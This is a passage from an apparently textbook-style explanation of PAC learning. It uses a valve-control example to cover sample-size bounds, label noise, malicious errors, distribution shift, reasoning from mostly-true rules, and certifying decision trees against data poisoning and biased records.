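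The guarantee allows for two kinds of failure. The rule is only approximately correct, because two rules may differ on a single case so unlikely that no sample of reasonable size will include it, and only probably so, because a random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. If a hundred companies each drew their own sample and ran the same learner with δ = 0.01, on average at most one would get a rule with an error above ε. That rule might fit the company's examples perfectly, so the company could not detect the problem from its log.

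### Deriving the number of examples

Vaughan (2011) states the guarantee for any finite hypothesis space H and any learner that returns a rule fitting all m examples. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. The derivation has four steps:

1. A bad rule gives the right answer for one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. Since the draws are independent, it fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
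3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. This is no greater than δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability that no bad rule survives is at least 1 − δ. The target rule always survives because it is in H and the labels are correct, so the learner always has a rule to return. Step 3 adds the probabilities as if no two bad rules could survive together, so fewer examples may be enough.

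For conjunctions of n yes/no inputs, |H| is 3^n, leaving out the rule "never", which makes almost no difference. With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound gives these numbers:

| Inputs | Possible cases | Conjunctions | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 791 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1,560 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion | 2,658 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 2 × 10^14 | 3,757 |

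With ten inputs, the bound requires 1,560 random examples, although there are only 1,024 possible cases. An expert who can label any case on request would do better to label all 1,024, which would determine the rule with certainty. A random sample of 1,560 does not guarantee this, because it may repeat common cases hundreds of times and miss rare ones. From eleven inputs upward, the required sample is smaller than the full table of cases, since each further input doubles the table but adds only about 110 examples to the sample.

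Kanade describes a simple learner for conjunctions. It starts with a rule that requires every condition and its negation. It then removes the conditions that each positive example violates, and ignores the negative examples. For the valve, the first rule requires both high and normal pressure, both a working and a broken valve, and both a faulty and a sound sensor. A positive example with high pressure, a working valve and no sensor fault violates three of these six conditions, which leaves the rule "high_pressure and valve_ok and not sensor_fault".

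If the labels are correct and the target rule is a conjunction, this learner can err only by keeping the valve shut when the target would open it. A positive example can never remove a condition that the target contains, so the learned rule always has at least the target's conditions, however unlucky the sample. Valiant's original definition required every learner to produce a rule that could miss some positive cases but could not give a false "yes". Depending on the tank, keeping the valve shut at high pressure could be the more dangerous mistake.

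Kanade's analysis of this learner shows that (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) examples are enough, which is 15,202 for ten inputs. The general bound also applies to this learner and shows that 1,560 are enough, so the first figure is larger only because its proof is looser.

Rules about numbers need a different argument, because there are infinitely many possible limits. In Kanade's example, inspectors accept a banana if its length and curvature are both within hidden limits, which form a rectangle on a graph. The learner returns the smallest rectangle containing all the accepted bananas in the sample, so it can be wrong only about bananas between its rectangle and the true one. We can draw a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough that a random banana falls in it with probability ε/4. If the sample includes a banana from each strip, the error is at most ε. All m examples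 miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to include a banana from every strip with probability at least 1 − δ. When ε and δ are both 0.01, that is 2,397 examples.

### When no rule in the space is right

Suppose the valve should open if the pressure is high or the tank is hot. No conjunction has this meaning, and once the log is varied enough, no conjunction will fit it. A learner can still return the conjunction that makes the fewest errors on the examples. The second step of the derivation then has to use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed proportion is likely to be from the true one. The requirement becomes:

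m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, no rule in the space then has a true error more than ε above its error on the examples. For ten inputs and the same values of ε and δ, this guarantee requires 77,957 examples, fifty times as many as before. If the chosen conjunction is wrong on 8 per cent of these examples, its error on new cases is at most 9 per cent. More examples cannot reduce the error below that of the best conjunction. A larger hypothesis space might contain a better rule, but it also increases ln|H| and therefore the number of examples needed.

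Finding the best conjunction is also difficult. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, notes that an efficient method would also solve the field's central open problem at the time, which was learning any number of conjunctions joined by "or". Belle and Juba (2019), in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, cite evidence that this learning problem is intractable.

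### Which rules a program can learn efficiently

Even with enough examples, a program needs a reasonably fast way to find a rule that fits them. This is easy for conjunctions. It is also easy for conjunctions of clauses with at most k propositions each, for any fixed k, because the program can start with every such clause and delete the ones that positive examples contradict.

Rule bases often have several rules with the same conclusion, which are harder to learn. Three rules that conclude open_valve are equivalent to one rule whose condition is three conjunctions joined by "or". Kanade proves that no efficient PAC learner can return rules in this form unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve a large family of hard problems, and few researchers believe they can.

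The proof uses one of those problems, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each point becomes a positive example and each line a negative one. Three conjunctions, one for each colour, can fit all the examples if and only if such a colouring exists. An efficient learner would therefore solve the colouring problem efficiently.

But one can also write any condition of this kind as a conjunction of three-part clauses, a form that can be learned efficiently. The bound then requires more data. With ten inputs, there are about 3^30 ways to choose three conjunctions, so 3,757 examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time. There are 1,160 clauses of up to three propositions, so there are 2^1160 sets of clauses, and the bound rises to 80,866 examples. The engineers also get a list of clauses instead of three readable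 rules.

Valiant pointed out more generally that if secure ciphers exist, some rules are easy to apply but impossible to learn efficiently. A computer with the key can easily evaluate a secure cipher, but nobody can work out the function from examples, even examples they choose themselves.

Belle and Juba describe the known results for rules with variables as mostly discouraging, and the positive ones usually depend on restricting the form of the rules. In 1994 De Raedt and Džeroski proved that sets of short clauses are PAC-learnable. Ge and Juba (2026) explain in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* that each example in that result is a complete small world in which every unlisted fact is false. The result therefore depends on the closed-world assumption as well as on random sampling.

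Learning a class of rules can take a lot of computation but few examples. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (2025) considers a language for defining categories, such as "a tank all of whose valves work". Learning efficiently in this language would contradict standard assumptions in cryptography, so the paper instead examines which algorithms learn from a modest number of examples. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (2026) uses a 1989 theorem that every Occam algorithm can learn from a modest number of examples. Roughly, an Occam algorithm returns a rule not much longer than necessary.

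The finite-space bound explains why this helps. Fewer than 2^101 rules can be written in 100 bits or less. If the target is one of them and the learner returns a shortest rule that fits, 7,462 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.01. There are so few short rules that a bad one is unlikely to fit the examples by luck. This justifies Popper's policy of returning a shortest solution, and the argument does not assume that short rules are more likely to be true.

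### Rare hazards

The PAC guarantee limits how often a rule is wrong, but not how much harm its errors do. If a dangerous condition occurs in 0.5 per cent of cases, a rule with an error rate of 1 per cent may be wrong every time that condition occurs.

The learner would probably see some hazards, since a sample of 1,560 random cases contains about eight on average. A rule that fits the whole sample classifies those correctly. But if the hazard takes many forms, the rule may still be wrong about nearly all other hazardous cases without violating the guarantee.

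The engineers can apply the bound to hazards alone. If they collect 1,560 random hazards, they can be 99 per cent confident that a conjunction fitting them all is wrong on at most 1 per cent of hazards. If one case in 200 is a hazard, they will need about 312,000 cases to collect that many. Creating hazards on a test rig is quicker, but the guarantee then applies to the mixture of hazards that the rig produces.

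A proof does not have this weakness. As with Kumar's earthquake models, it covers rare conditions as fully as common ones.

### One failure in a billion

Engineers can also test a finished rule on new random cases. This tests only one rule, so ln|H| drops out of the formula. If the rule passes (1/ε) ln(1/δ) tests without a failure, its error is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the rule must pass about 3/ε tests. That means about 300 tests for an error rate of at most 1 per cent, and about three billion for at most one in a billion.

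Some industries do set targets this low. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of fewer than 10^−9 failures per hour for critical aircraft systems. They don't find it excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a rate. A system with a failure probability of 10^−9 on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10^10 hours. Running one copy until it fails would take 1,141,550 years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A single failure would also be too little evidence for a satisfactory estimate.

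Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent ones show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and correcting them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total running time increased almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Any correction may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. Retraining a set of learned rules would raise the same problem, because the earlier tests were run on different rules.

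Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing to reach the first expected failure at this rate. The valve advisor could be such a system. However, 16 days of testing means about 14 million tests, and someone has to know the right answer to each. For learned rules, that usually means asking an expert, who could not judge so many cases.

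In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so much of the doubt had moved to whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers were correct. They also said they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and the evidence available. They saw proof as a different kind of evidence, one that bears on the probability that a system has no faults at all. But they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

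### Deduction from rules that are mostly true

Expert systems chain rules and theorem provers combine them in proofs, and both normally treat the rules as true. A PAC learner provides rules that are true in, say, 99 per cent of cases, so it is not obvious how far to trust conclusions drawn from them.

Valiant proposed a way to work this out in 2000. Under his PAC-semantics, a formula is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε in a case drawn from the distribution. Juba shows that ordinary deduction still works, but that the errors of the premises can add up. Suppose five rules, each 99 per cent valid, together entail a conclusion. The conclusion can be false only when at least one of the rules is false. Each rule is false in at most 1 per cent of cases, so the conclusion is false in at most 5 per cent and is at least 95 per cent valid. With a hundred such rules, the errors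 could add up to 100 per cent, so there is no guarantee.

Juba proves that adding the rules' failure rates gives the best general guarantee possible without knowing more about the distribution. The five rules might fail in five separate groups of cases, each making up 1 per cent of the total, or they might all fail in the same cases, which would leave the conclusion 99 per cent valid. Multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times gives a higher figure for a hundred rules, 37 per cent, but this assumes that the rules fail independently.

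The loss depends on how many different imperfect rules a proof uses, not on how many steps it has. If a proof uses one learned rule fifty times, the 1 per cent loss counts only once, and a definition that is true in every case adds no loss.

The values of δ also add up. If each of the five rules is 99 per cent valid with 99 per cent confidence, all five are 99 per cent valid with at least 95 per cent confidence. For a conclusion that depends on a hundred learned conjunctions, the engineers could guarantee 99 per cent validity with 99 per cent confidence by setting ε and δ to 0.0001 for each conjunction. With ten inputs, each conjunction then needs 201,965 examples instead of 1,560, but the engineers can use one log for all the rules if it records every fact the rules mention.

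High validity can also be misleading when a rule's condition is rarely met, because an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. If fires occur in 0.1 per cent of cases, the rule "if there is a fire, open the valve" is at least 99.9 per cent valid, even if opening the valve is wrong in every fire.

Valiant called his system robust logics. *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) describes how it works. Each example is a scene, a record of which facts hold among some objects. For a fact that is sometimes missing, a PAC learner finds a condition that predicts it, such as "at least two of these three warnings are on". The engine then applies the learned rules by forward chaining to fill in missing facts. In 2008, Michael and Valiant used rules of this kind to complete sentences. A later system based on the approach tied for first place in the first Winograd Schema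 Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning about what pronouns refer to.

### Answering questions without writing down the rules

Juba's method of implicit learning goes straight from the examples to an answer. His illustration is an aviary where every bird flies unless it is a penguin, and all penguins eat fish. A visitor at feeding time can see what some of the birds eat, but not whether they can fly. To estimate how many can fly, the method takes birds at random and tries to prove for each one that it flies:

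1. If the visitor saw that a bird does not eat fish, the background knowledge proves that it isn't a penguin and therefore flies.
2. If the visitor did not see what a bird eats, there is no proof.
3. The share of birds with a proof is a cautious estimate of the share that can fly.

Suppose the method finds a proof for 560 of 600 birds, or 93 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of provable cases is no more than five percentage points lower, so at least 88 per cent of the birds can fly. The method never chooses a rule, so the number of examples needed does not depend on how many rules are possible, and there is no difficult search for the best imperfect rule. It counts directly how often the whole proof succeeds, so it does not have to add up the errors of separate rules. Its main restriction is that the proofs have to be simple enough for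 a program to find quickly.

This produces a collection of small proofs about individual cases, but no general rule that a person can inspect. Juba's 2019 method does produce general rules. It searches backward from the question, as MYCIN did, and when it reaches a statement that the examples support, it adds that statement to the premises. It then returns an ordinary proof and a list of the learned rules the proof needed. For example, given a definition of legitimate behaviour and a set of legitimate transactions, the method could learn which visible properties guarantee legitimacy, and investigators could then examine any transaction that lacks them.

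This method accepts a rule if no example contradicts it, so it works only if counterexamples are sometimes visible. In a survey, for instance, some may be hidden because people with unusually high incomes refuse to state them. Ge and Juba write η for the probability that a violation is visible in the data. The method then needs 1/η times as many examples, so if only one violation in ten is visible, the 300 failure-free cases become 3,000. If violations are never visible, no number of examples is enough, because the data would be the same whether the rule always held or often failed.

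Belle and Juba extended implicit learning to rules about infinitely many objects. Objects that neither the background knowledge nor the question mentions are interchangeable, so to answer questions about particular objects, it is enough to check a rule on the objects that are mentioned and a few others. Ge and Juba object that this justifies the rule only for the objects checked.

Their own method, published in October 2026, proves general statements. In their example, the background knowledge is that all squirrels live in trees and eat nuts, and the question is whether all squirrels are grey. In the data, every tree-dweller is grey but some nut-eaters are not. The program accepts "every tree-dweller is grey" as a learned rule and rejects "every nut-eater is grey". It then resolves the accepted rule with the background knowledge to prove that all squirrels are grey, without listing any squirrels.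 The number of examples it needs depends on how much the prover has to hold in memory at once.

The probability in this guarantee applies to whole worlds, not individuals. "All squirrels are grey" is 90 per cent valid if at least 90 per cent of worlds contain no squirrel of another colour. This standard is hard to meet when a world contains many individuals. If each of a plant's 1,000 valves has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being faulty, "every valve works" is true in only 37 per cent of such plants.

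Ge and Juba assume that the recorded facts are correct, and their method is guaranteed to find a proof only if there are suitable rules that hold in every case. A single counterexample eliminates a rule. Other researchers have extended the approach. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020) applies implicit learning to noisy numerical data, and *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (2026) applies it to questions about probabilities. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (2024) uses the finite-space bound to screen the proposals at each step of a chain of reasoning, and derives a guarantee for the whole chain when the number of steps is limited.

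### Machine-checked learning theory

The theorems of learning theory are mathematics, so a proof assistant can check them. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) lists several projects that do this. One used Lean to prove that decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single question, are PAC-learnable. Bagnall and Stewart built a system in Coq, now called Rocq, for proving bounds on the error of particular trained models.

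The work has grown quickly in 2026. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised a large part of statistical learning theory in Lean. People designed the proof strategies and AI agents worked out the detailed steps. In the process they found and repaired unstated assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks. It is easy to leave out the assumption that every event in a proof has a well-defined probability, which can fail for some infinite hypothesis spaces. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) examines a condition of this kind, with results checked in Lean. Some new theorems now come with formal proofs from the start. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) specifies which of its results Lean has checked and notes that one later extension is not among them.

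A checked proof removes doubt about whether the guarantee follows from its premises. For the finite-space bound, Lean can confirm that 1,560 independent, correctly labelled examples are enough for a conjunction of ten inputs. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and correctly labelled, so anyone applying it to a tank has to find out whether the way the operators kept the log meets those assumptions.

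## Wrong, unrepresentative and hostile examples

The four labelled cases that proved the valve rule did so only on the premise that every label was correct. Suppose the operator makes one slip and labels 111 (high pressure, a working valve and a sensor fault) as yes. Again only one conjunction fits:

1. 110 and 111 are both yes. They differ only in the sensor, so the rule must ignore it.
2. 010 is no, so the rule requires high_pressure.
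3. 100 is no, so the rule requires valve_ok.

The learner returns "high_pressure and valve_ok", which fits all four examples but opens the valve even when the sensor is faulty. Labelling the other four cases would not reveal the error, because the wrong rule correctly answers no for each of them.

Repeating the labels does help. Suppose the operator labels each of the four cases three times, and at most one of the twelve labels is wrong. The target rule then disagrees with at most one label. Every other conjunction gets at least one case wrong, so it disagrees with at least two labels, because at least two of the three labels for that case are right. The examples therefore prove the rule again. To allow for b wrong labels, the operator needs to label each case 2b + 1 times. This works only for slips, because an operator who believes that 111 should be yes will label it wrongly every time.

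*Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) studies proofs of this kind for single answers. A certificate is a set of training examples chosen so that all the rules in the hypothesis space that make at most b mistakes on them give the new case the same answer. That answer is correct if the target rule is in the space and at most b of these examples are wrong.

Such a certificate can consist of just three examples. Suppose engineers plot each case by pressure and temperature, and the target rule separates yes from no by a straight line. If a new case lies inside a triangle whose corners are all yes, no straight line can separate it from all three corners, so the three examples prove that it is yes if their labels are correct. Other certificates are much longer. If exactly one of 1,000 valves is faulty, proving by elimination that the last valve is the faulty one requires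 a result for each of the other 999. In the worst case, allowing for b errors multiplies the length of a certificate by at least b + 1.

### Random mistakes in the labels

A log of thousands of entries probably contains more than one error. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) assume that each label is independently wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. A search sometimes misses contraband, or finds it on an innocent traveller because someone else hid it there.

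A learner that must fit every example fails under these conditions. With 10 per cent noise, a log of 1,560 entries has about 156 wrong labels, and probably no conjunction fits them all. The learner should instead return the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Inductive logic programming often has a similar aim, which Cropper and Dumančić describe as entailing as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

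Angluin and Laird show that this works if there are enough examples:

1. The target rule disagrees with an example only when the label is wrong, so its expected rate of disagreement is η.
2. A rule with true error d disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. Its expected rate is d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η, which equals η + d(1 − 2η).
3. A bad rule, with an error of at least ε, therefore disagrees more often than the target by at least ε(1 − 2η).
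4. If no observed rate is off by as much as half this gap, every bad rule disagrees with more examples than the target does, and the learner will not choose it.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the fourth step holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²)) ln(2|H|/δ)

For conjunctions of ten inputs, |H| is 3^10. With ε = δ = 0.01 and 10 per cent noise, the target disagrees with 10 per cent of examples and a bad rule with at least 10.8 per cent. Telling them apart takes about 509,000 examples by this formula, compared with 1,560 when every label is correct. At 40 per cent noise, it takes about 8.1 million. At 50 per cent, no number is enough, because every label is as likely to be wrong as right, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains.

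Most of the increase comes from the looseness of the bound, since the formula gives about 326,000 even when η is zero. In 1987 Laird had already calculated a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends his result to infinite hypothesis spaces.

With ten inputs, 509,000 examples average about 500 for each of the 1,024 possible cases, so engineers could decide the common cases by a majority vote of their labels, without assuming that the rule is a conjunction. With twenty inputs, the formula gives about 852,000 examples for more than a million possible cases. Most cases then have one label or none, so engineers need that assumption.

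Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for conjunctions without negations. Angluin and Laird avoid this search by testing each condition separately. To decide whether the rule should require valve_ok, their method checks the entries where the valve was broken. If the target requires a working valve, all of these should be labelled no, and only about 10 per cent will be wrongly labelled yes. If far more are labelled yes, the method drops the condition. A condition that almost every case satisfies makes little difference whether it is kept or dropped. The resulting conjunction may not have the fewest disagreements, but with high probability its error is below ε.

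The engineers do not need to know the noise rate η in advance. No rule has an expected rate of disagreement with the labels below η, and the target has exactly η, so the lowest observed rate estimates η. This works only if the target is in the hypothesis space. If the best conjunction disagrees with 10 per cent of a log, either 10 per cent of the labels are wrong or the right rule is not a conjunction, and the engineers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

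Another premise is that the chance of an error is the same for every case. Suppose high pressure, a working valve and a sensor fault occur together in 2 per cent of cases, and operators wrongly open the valve in 60 per cent of these but make no other mistakes. Only 1.2 per cent of the labels are then wrong, and the target rule disagrees with exactly those. The rule "high_pressure and valve_ok" disagrees with only 0.8 per cent, because it matches the operators' usual mistake. The learner will choose this rule, and a longer log makes this error more certain. Angluin and Laird give a similar example with two cases. If every case is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one, the target still has the lowest expected disagreement, but the gap may be very small.

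### Errors without a pattern

Real errors may follow no convenient pattern. A hardware fault, for example, can garble a whole batch of entries, including the inputs. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* therefore studies the worst case. Each example has some probability of coming from an adversary who knows the target rule and the learner's state and can make up both the case and its label. Kearns and Li prove that, for almost any hypothesis space, no learner can guarantee an error below ε, however much data it has, unless that probability is below ε/(1 + ε).

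The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose ε is 0.01, which makes the limit 1/101, and the target is either "high_pressure" (rule A) or "valve_ok" (rule B):

1. Under rule A, 99 per cent of genuine positive examples have high pressure and a working valve. The other 1 per cent have high pressure and a broken valve.
2. Under rule B, 99 per cent are again the common case. The other 1 per cent have normal pressure and a working valve.
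3. In each situation, the adversary replaces one positive example in 101 with the rare case from the other situation.
4. Either way, out of 101 positive examples, on average 99 are the common case and one is each of the rare cases.

The adversary does the same with the negative examples, so the learner cannot tell which rule is right. The two rules give opposite answers for both rare cases, and each case makes up 1 per cent of the genuine positive or negative examples. Any rule the learner returns therefore has an error of at least 1 per cent in one of the situations.

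A learner can reach 99 per cent accuracy when 40 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, but not when an adversary controls 1 per cent of the examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still says that the error essentially cannot be reduced below the adversary's share. Kearns and Li show that when this share is below ε/4, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is enough, given a large sample and unlimited computing time.

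Learners that use only positive examples tolerate a much lower error rate. For conjunctions of n inputs, Kearns and Li put the limit below ε/(n − 1), which is about one example in 900 for ten inputs and ε = 0.01. The simple learner that deletes every condition a positive example violates uses only positive examples, and one example wrongly labelled positive can make it delete a condition the rule needs. The same limit applies even when the only errors are random mislabellings. Negative examples are therefore worth collecting, although this learner doesn't need them when every label is right.

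### Examples from the wrong conditions

A log can also be accurate but describe the wrong cases. The PAC guarantee lets a learner neglect cases that are very rare in training, but those cases may be common elsewhere. Angluin and Laird's customs official, for example, might learn a rule that fails at other border crossings.

The error can still be bounded if the change is limited. If the right answers stay the same and no event is more than w times as likely in use as in training, a rule whose error was at most ε in training has an error of at most wε in use, because the cases it gets wrong are one such event. For example, if sensor faults made up 0.5 per cent of the log but make up 10 per cent of cases at an older plant, w is at least 20, so a bound of 1 per cent in training becomes a bound of at least 20 per cent there. The error can actually grow 20-fold. A rule that is wrong about every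 sensor fault and nothing else has an error of 0.5 per cent in the log and 10 per cent at the older plant.

If cases arise in use that could never have arisen in training, no value of w is large enough, and the training error alone gives no bound on the error in use. Engineers who know that such cases make up at most 2 per cent of the total can assume the rule is wrong in all of them and add 2 percentage points to the bound for the rest.

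Engineers can look for a shift by comparing how often each input is true in the log and in recent cases. They can also train a classifier to tell logged cases from recent ones. If it does better than chance on cases it was not trained on, the distributions differ.

Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose high pressure and sensor faults each occur in 10 per cent of cases, both in the log and in use. In the log they are independent, so they coincide in 1 per cent of cases, but in use they always occur together. Comparing one input at a time reveals no difference, although w is at least 10. A test can also miss rare events. If a condition that was impossible in training occurs once in 1,000 cases of use, a sample of 1,000 recent cases has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If the owners fill the tank with a different gas, the inputs may look exactly as before while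 the right action changes.

Having an expert label about 300 randomly chosen cases from the new plant avoids several of these problems. If the rule gets them all right, its error rate there is at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds whatever w is, and even if the right action has changed, but only for conditions as they were when the engineers drew the sample.

### Planted examples

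In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to change a particular answer. Someone might plant entries in a lender's records so that the resulting model approves a certain loan. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) describes Antidote, a program that can sometimes prove that such an attack made no difference. It assumes that the attacker added at most n examples, which could be any of those in the data. If the learner would give a case the same answer no matter which n or fewer examples were removed, the attacker cannot have changed that answer.

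Their small illustration has 13 numbers, each coloured white or black. The tree asks one question, whether a number is at most 10. Seven white and two black numbers are on that side, and four black ones are on the other, so the tree classifies 5 as white. Checking by brute force whether two planted numbers could have caused this means training 92 trees. Antidote's reasoning covers all of them at once:

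1. After the removal of any two numbers, "at most 10" is still a best question.
2. Removing two white numbers from that side leaves five white out of seven, or 71 per cent.
3. Removing both black numbers leaves only white ones.
4. White's share is therefore always between 71 and 100 per cent, and the answer for 5 is always white.

In a larger training set, the best question may depend on which examples the attacker planted. Antidote calculates a range for each question's score and keeps every question that could be the best. It follows only the path taken by the case being classified, so it never has to represent whole trees. A finished proof is reliable, but because the ranges are sometimes wider than necessary, a failed proof does not show that an attack is possible.

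Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets: iris flowers, two sets of breast-cancer records, and handwritten ones and sevens in two versions, greyscale and pure black and white. The digits had 13,007 training examples, and the researchers tried to prove that planted examples could not have changed the answers for 100 test images. For greyscale digits and trees two questions deep, they proved this for 38 of the 100 images with 64 planted examples, about 0.5 per cent of the training set. Checking one image by brute force would have required training more than 10^174 trees. For one image, the proof held for up to 192 planted examples.

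Antidote has two versions. The faster one merges the possibilities at each step, which loses precision, while the slower one keeps them separate. For black-and-white digits, trees three questions deep and n = 64, the faster version proved 15 answers in an average of 0.7 seconds, and the slower one proved 52 in 32 seconds. With trees one question deeper, the slower version's average time rose to 933 seconds. On greyscale digits at depth three, the slower version ran out of time on every image.

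### Biased records

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extend the method to wrong labels and missing examples. The user describes the suspected bias, for instance that a company wrongly rejected at most one Black applicant. If c of the N examples on a branch have a certain label, then:

- with up to m examples missing, the true share of that label is between c/(N + m) and (c + m)/(N + m);
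- with up to l labels wrong, it is between (c − l)/N and (c + l)/N, within the limits of 0 and 1.

Suppose a branch has five applicants, four of them hired. With one example missing, the share hired is between 4/6 and 5/6. With one wrong label, it is between 3/5 and 1. Either way, the branch's answer is still "hire". Missing examples could have any values, so there may be infinitely many possible training sets, but the calculation is just as short.

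The next table gives the percentage of test cases for which Meyer and colleagues proved that the answer would stay the same, for different shares of possibly wrong labels. The three datasets concern income, reoffending and drug use.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy | 0.05% wrong | 0.2% wrong | 0.4% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 83% | 95.8 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory |
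| COMPAS | 4,629 | 64% | 81.9 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 76% | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |

The percentages overstate how robust Drug Consumption is, because 0.2 per cent of its labels is only two or three, compared with about 65 for Adult Income.

The proofs were also unevenly distributed among groups. On COMPAS, which contains records from the American justice system, the method allowed for 0.4 per cent wrong labels and produced proofs for 50.4 per cent of White women and no Black people. Random changes to the data also reversed more answers for Black people, so the gap is probably not just a weakness of the method. The gap nearly disappeared when Meyer and colleagues assumed that the records understated White people's offending instead of overstating Black people's. Choosing between those assumptions means making a claim about policing that no calculation on the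 records can settle.

### A stable answer can be wrong

Meyer and colleagues warn that their method may prove that a model will always give a case the wrong answer. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a learner that ignores its examples and always answers no is perfectly stable. Their own figures show that stable but wrong answers are common. With 0.05 per cent of labels in doubt, they proved 81.9 per cent of the COMPAS answers stable, but the tree's accuracy was only 64 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of the test cases must have answers that are provably stable and wrong according to the records.

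A stability proof is thus about the learner and a range of possible training sets. Blum and colleagues' certificates can establish that an answer is correct because they also assume that the target rule is in the hypothesis space. The decision-tree proofs do not need this assumption, so they are easier to apply, but they do not establish that the answer is correct.

Another defence is to divide the examples into separate groups, train one model on each, and let the models vote. If each example's group doesn't depend on the other examples, a planted example can affect only one model, so it can shift an answer's lead by at most two votes. When one answer leads by more than 2n votes, n planted examples cannot have put it in front.

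*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method for unmodified training procedures that is both sound and complete. In principle, if this method fails to certify an answer, an attack within the stated limits exists, whereas a failure by Antidote does not show this. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies how to find the smallest set of training labels whose change could reverse a decision. A rejected loan applicant could check those labels and contest the decision if any of them is wrong. This is perhaps the most practical use of such methods, because it directs people to the few examples worth checking.

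### Checking, enforcing and arguing for the assumptions

Some assumptions about examples leave traces in the data, and some can be made true by collecting the data carefully. Others rest on knowledge of the subject. Most need a little of each:

| Assumption | Evidence in the data | Help from careful collection | What needs domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are correct, or wrong only at random | Different labels for the same inputs | Two people label each case separately | They do not share a misunderstanding |
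| Examples are independent | Successive entries that are nearly copies | Choose entries at random times | No single cause affects many entries |
| Use resembles training | Differences in the recorded inputs | Draw examples at random from actual use | Conditions will stay the same |
| At most n examples are planted | Usually little | Limit and record who can add entries | Nobody got round those limits |
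| The inputs determine the answer | Different labels for the same inputs | Record more inputs | Nothing else matters |
| The target rule is in the hypothesis space | No rule fits | None | How the tank and its controls work |

The evidence in the second column can count against an assumption but rarely establishes it. It can also be ambiguous, since different labels for the same inputs may mean either that an operator made a mistake or that the right action depends on something missing from the log. Having two operators label the same moment separately helps show which. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. An input is probably missing if they agree each time but the label for the same inputs changes from day to day.

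Double labelling also gives an estimate of the noise. Two people who each make independent mistakes in 10 per cent of cases will disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. The estimate will be too low if both learned the job from the same faulty manual, since their shared mistakes produce no disagreement.

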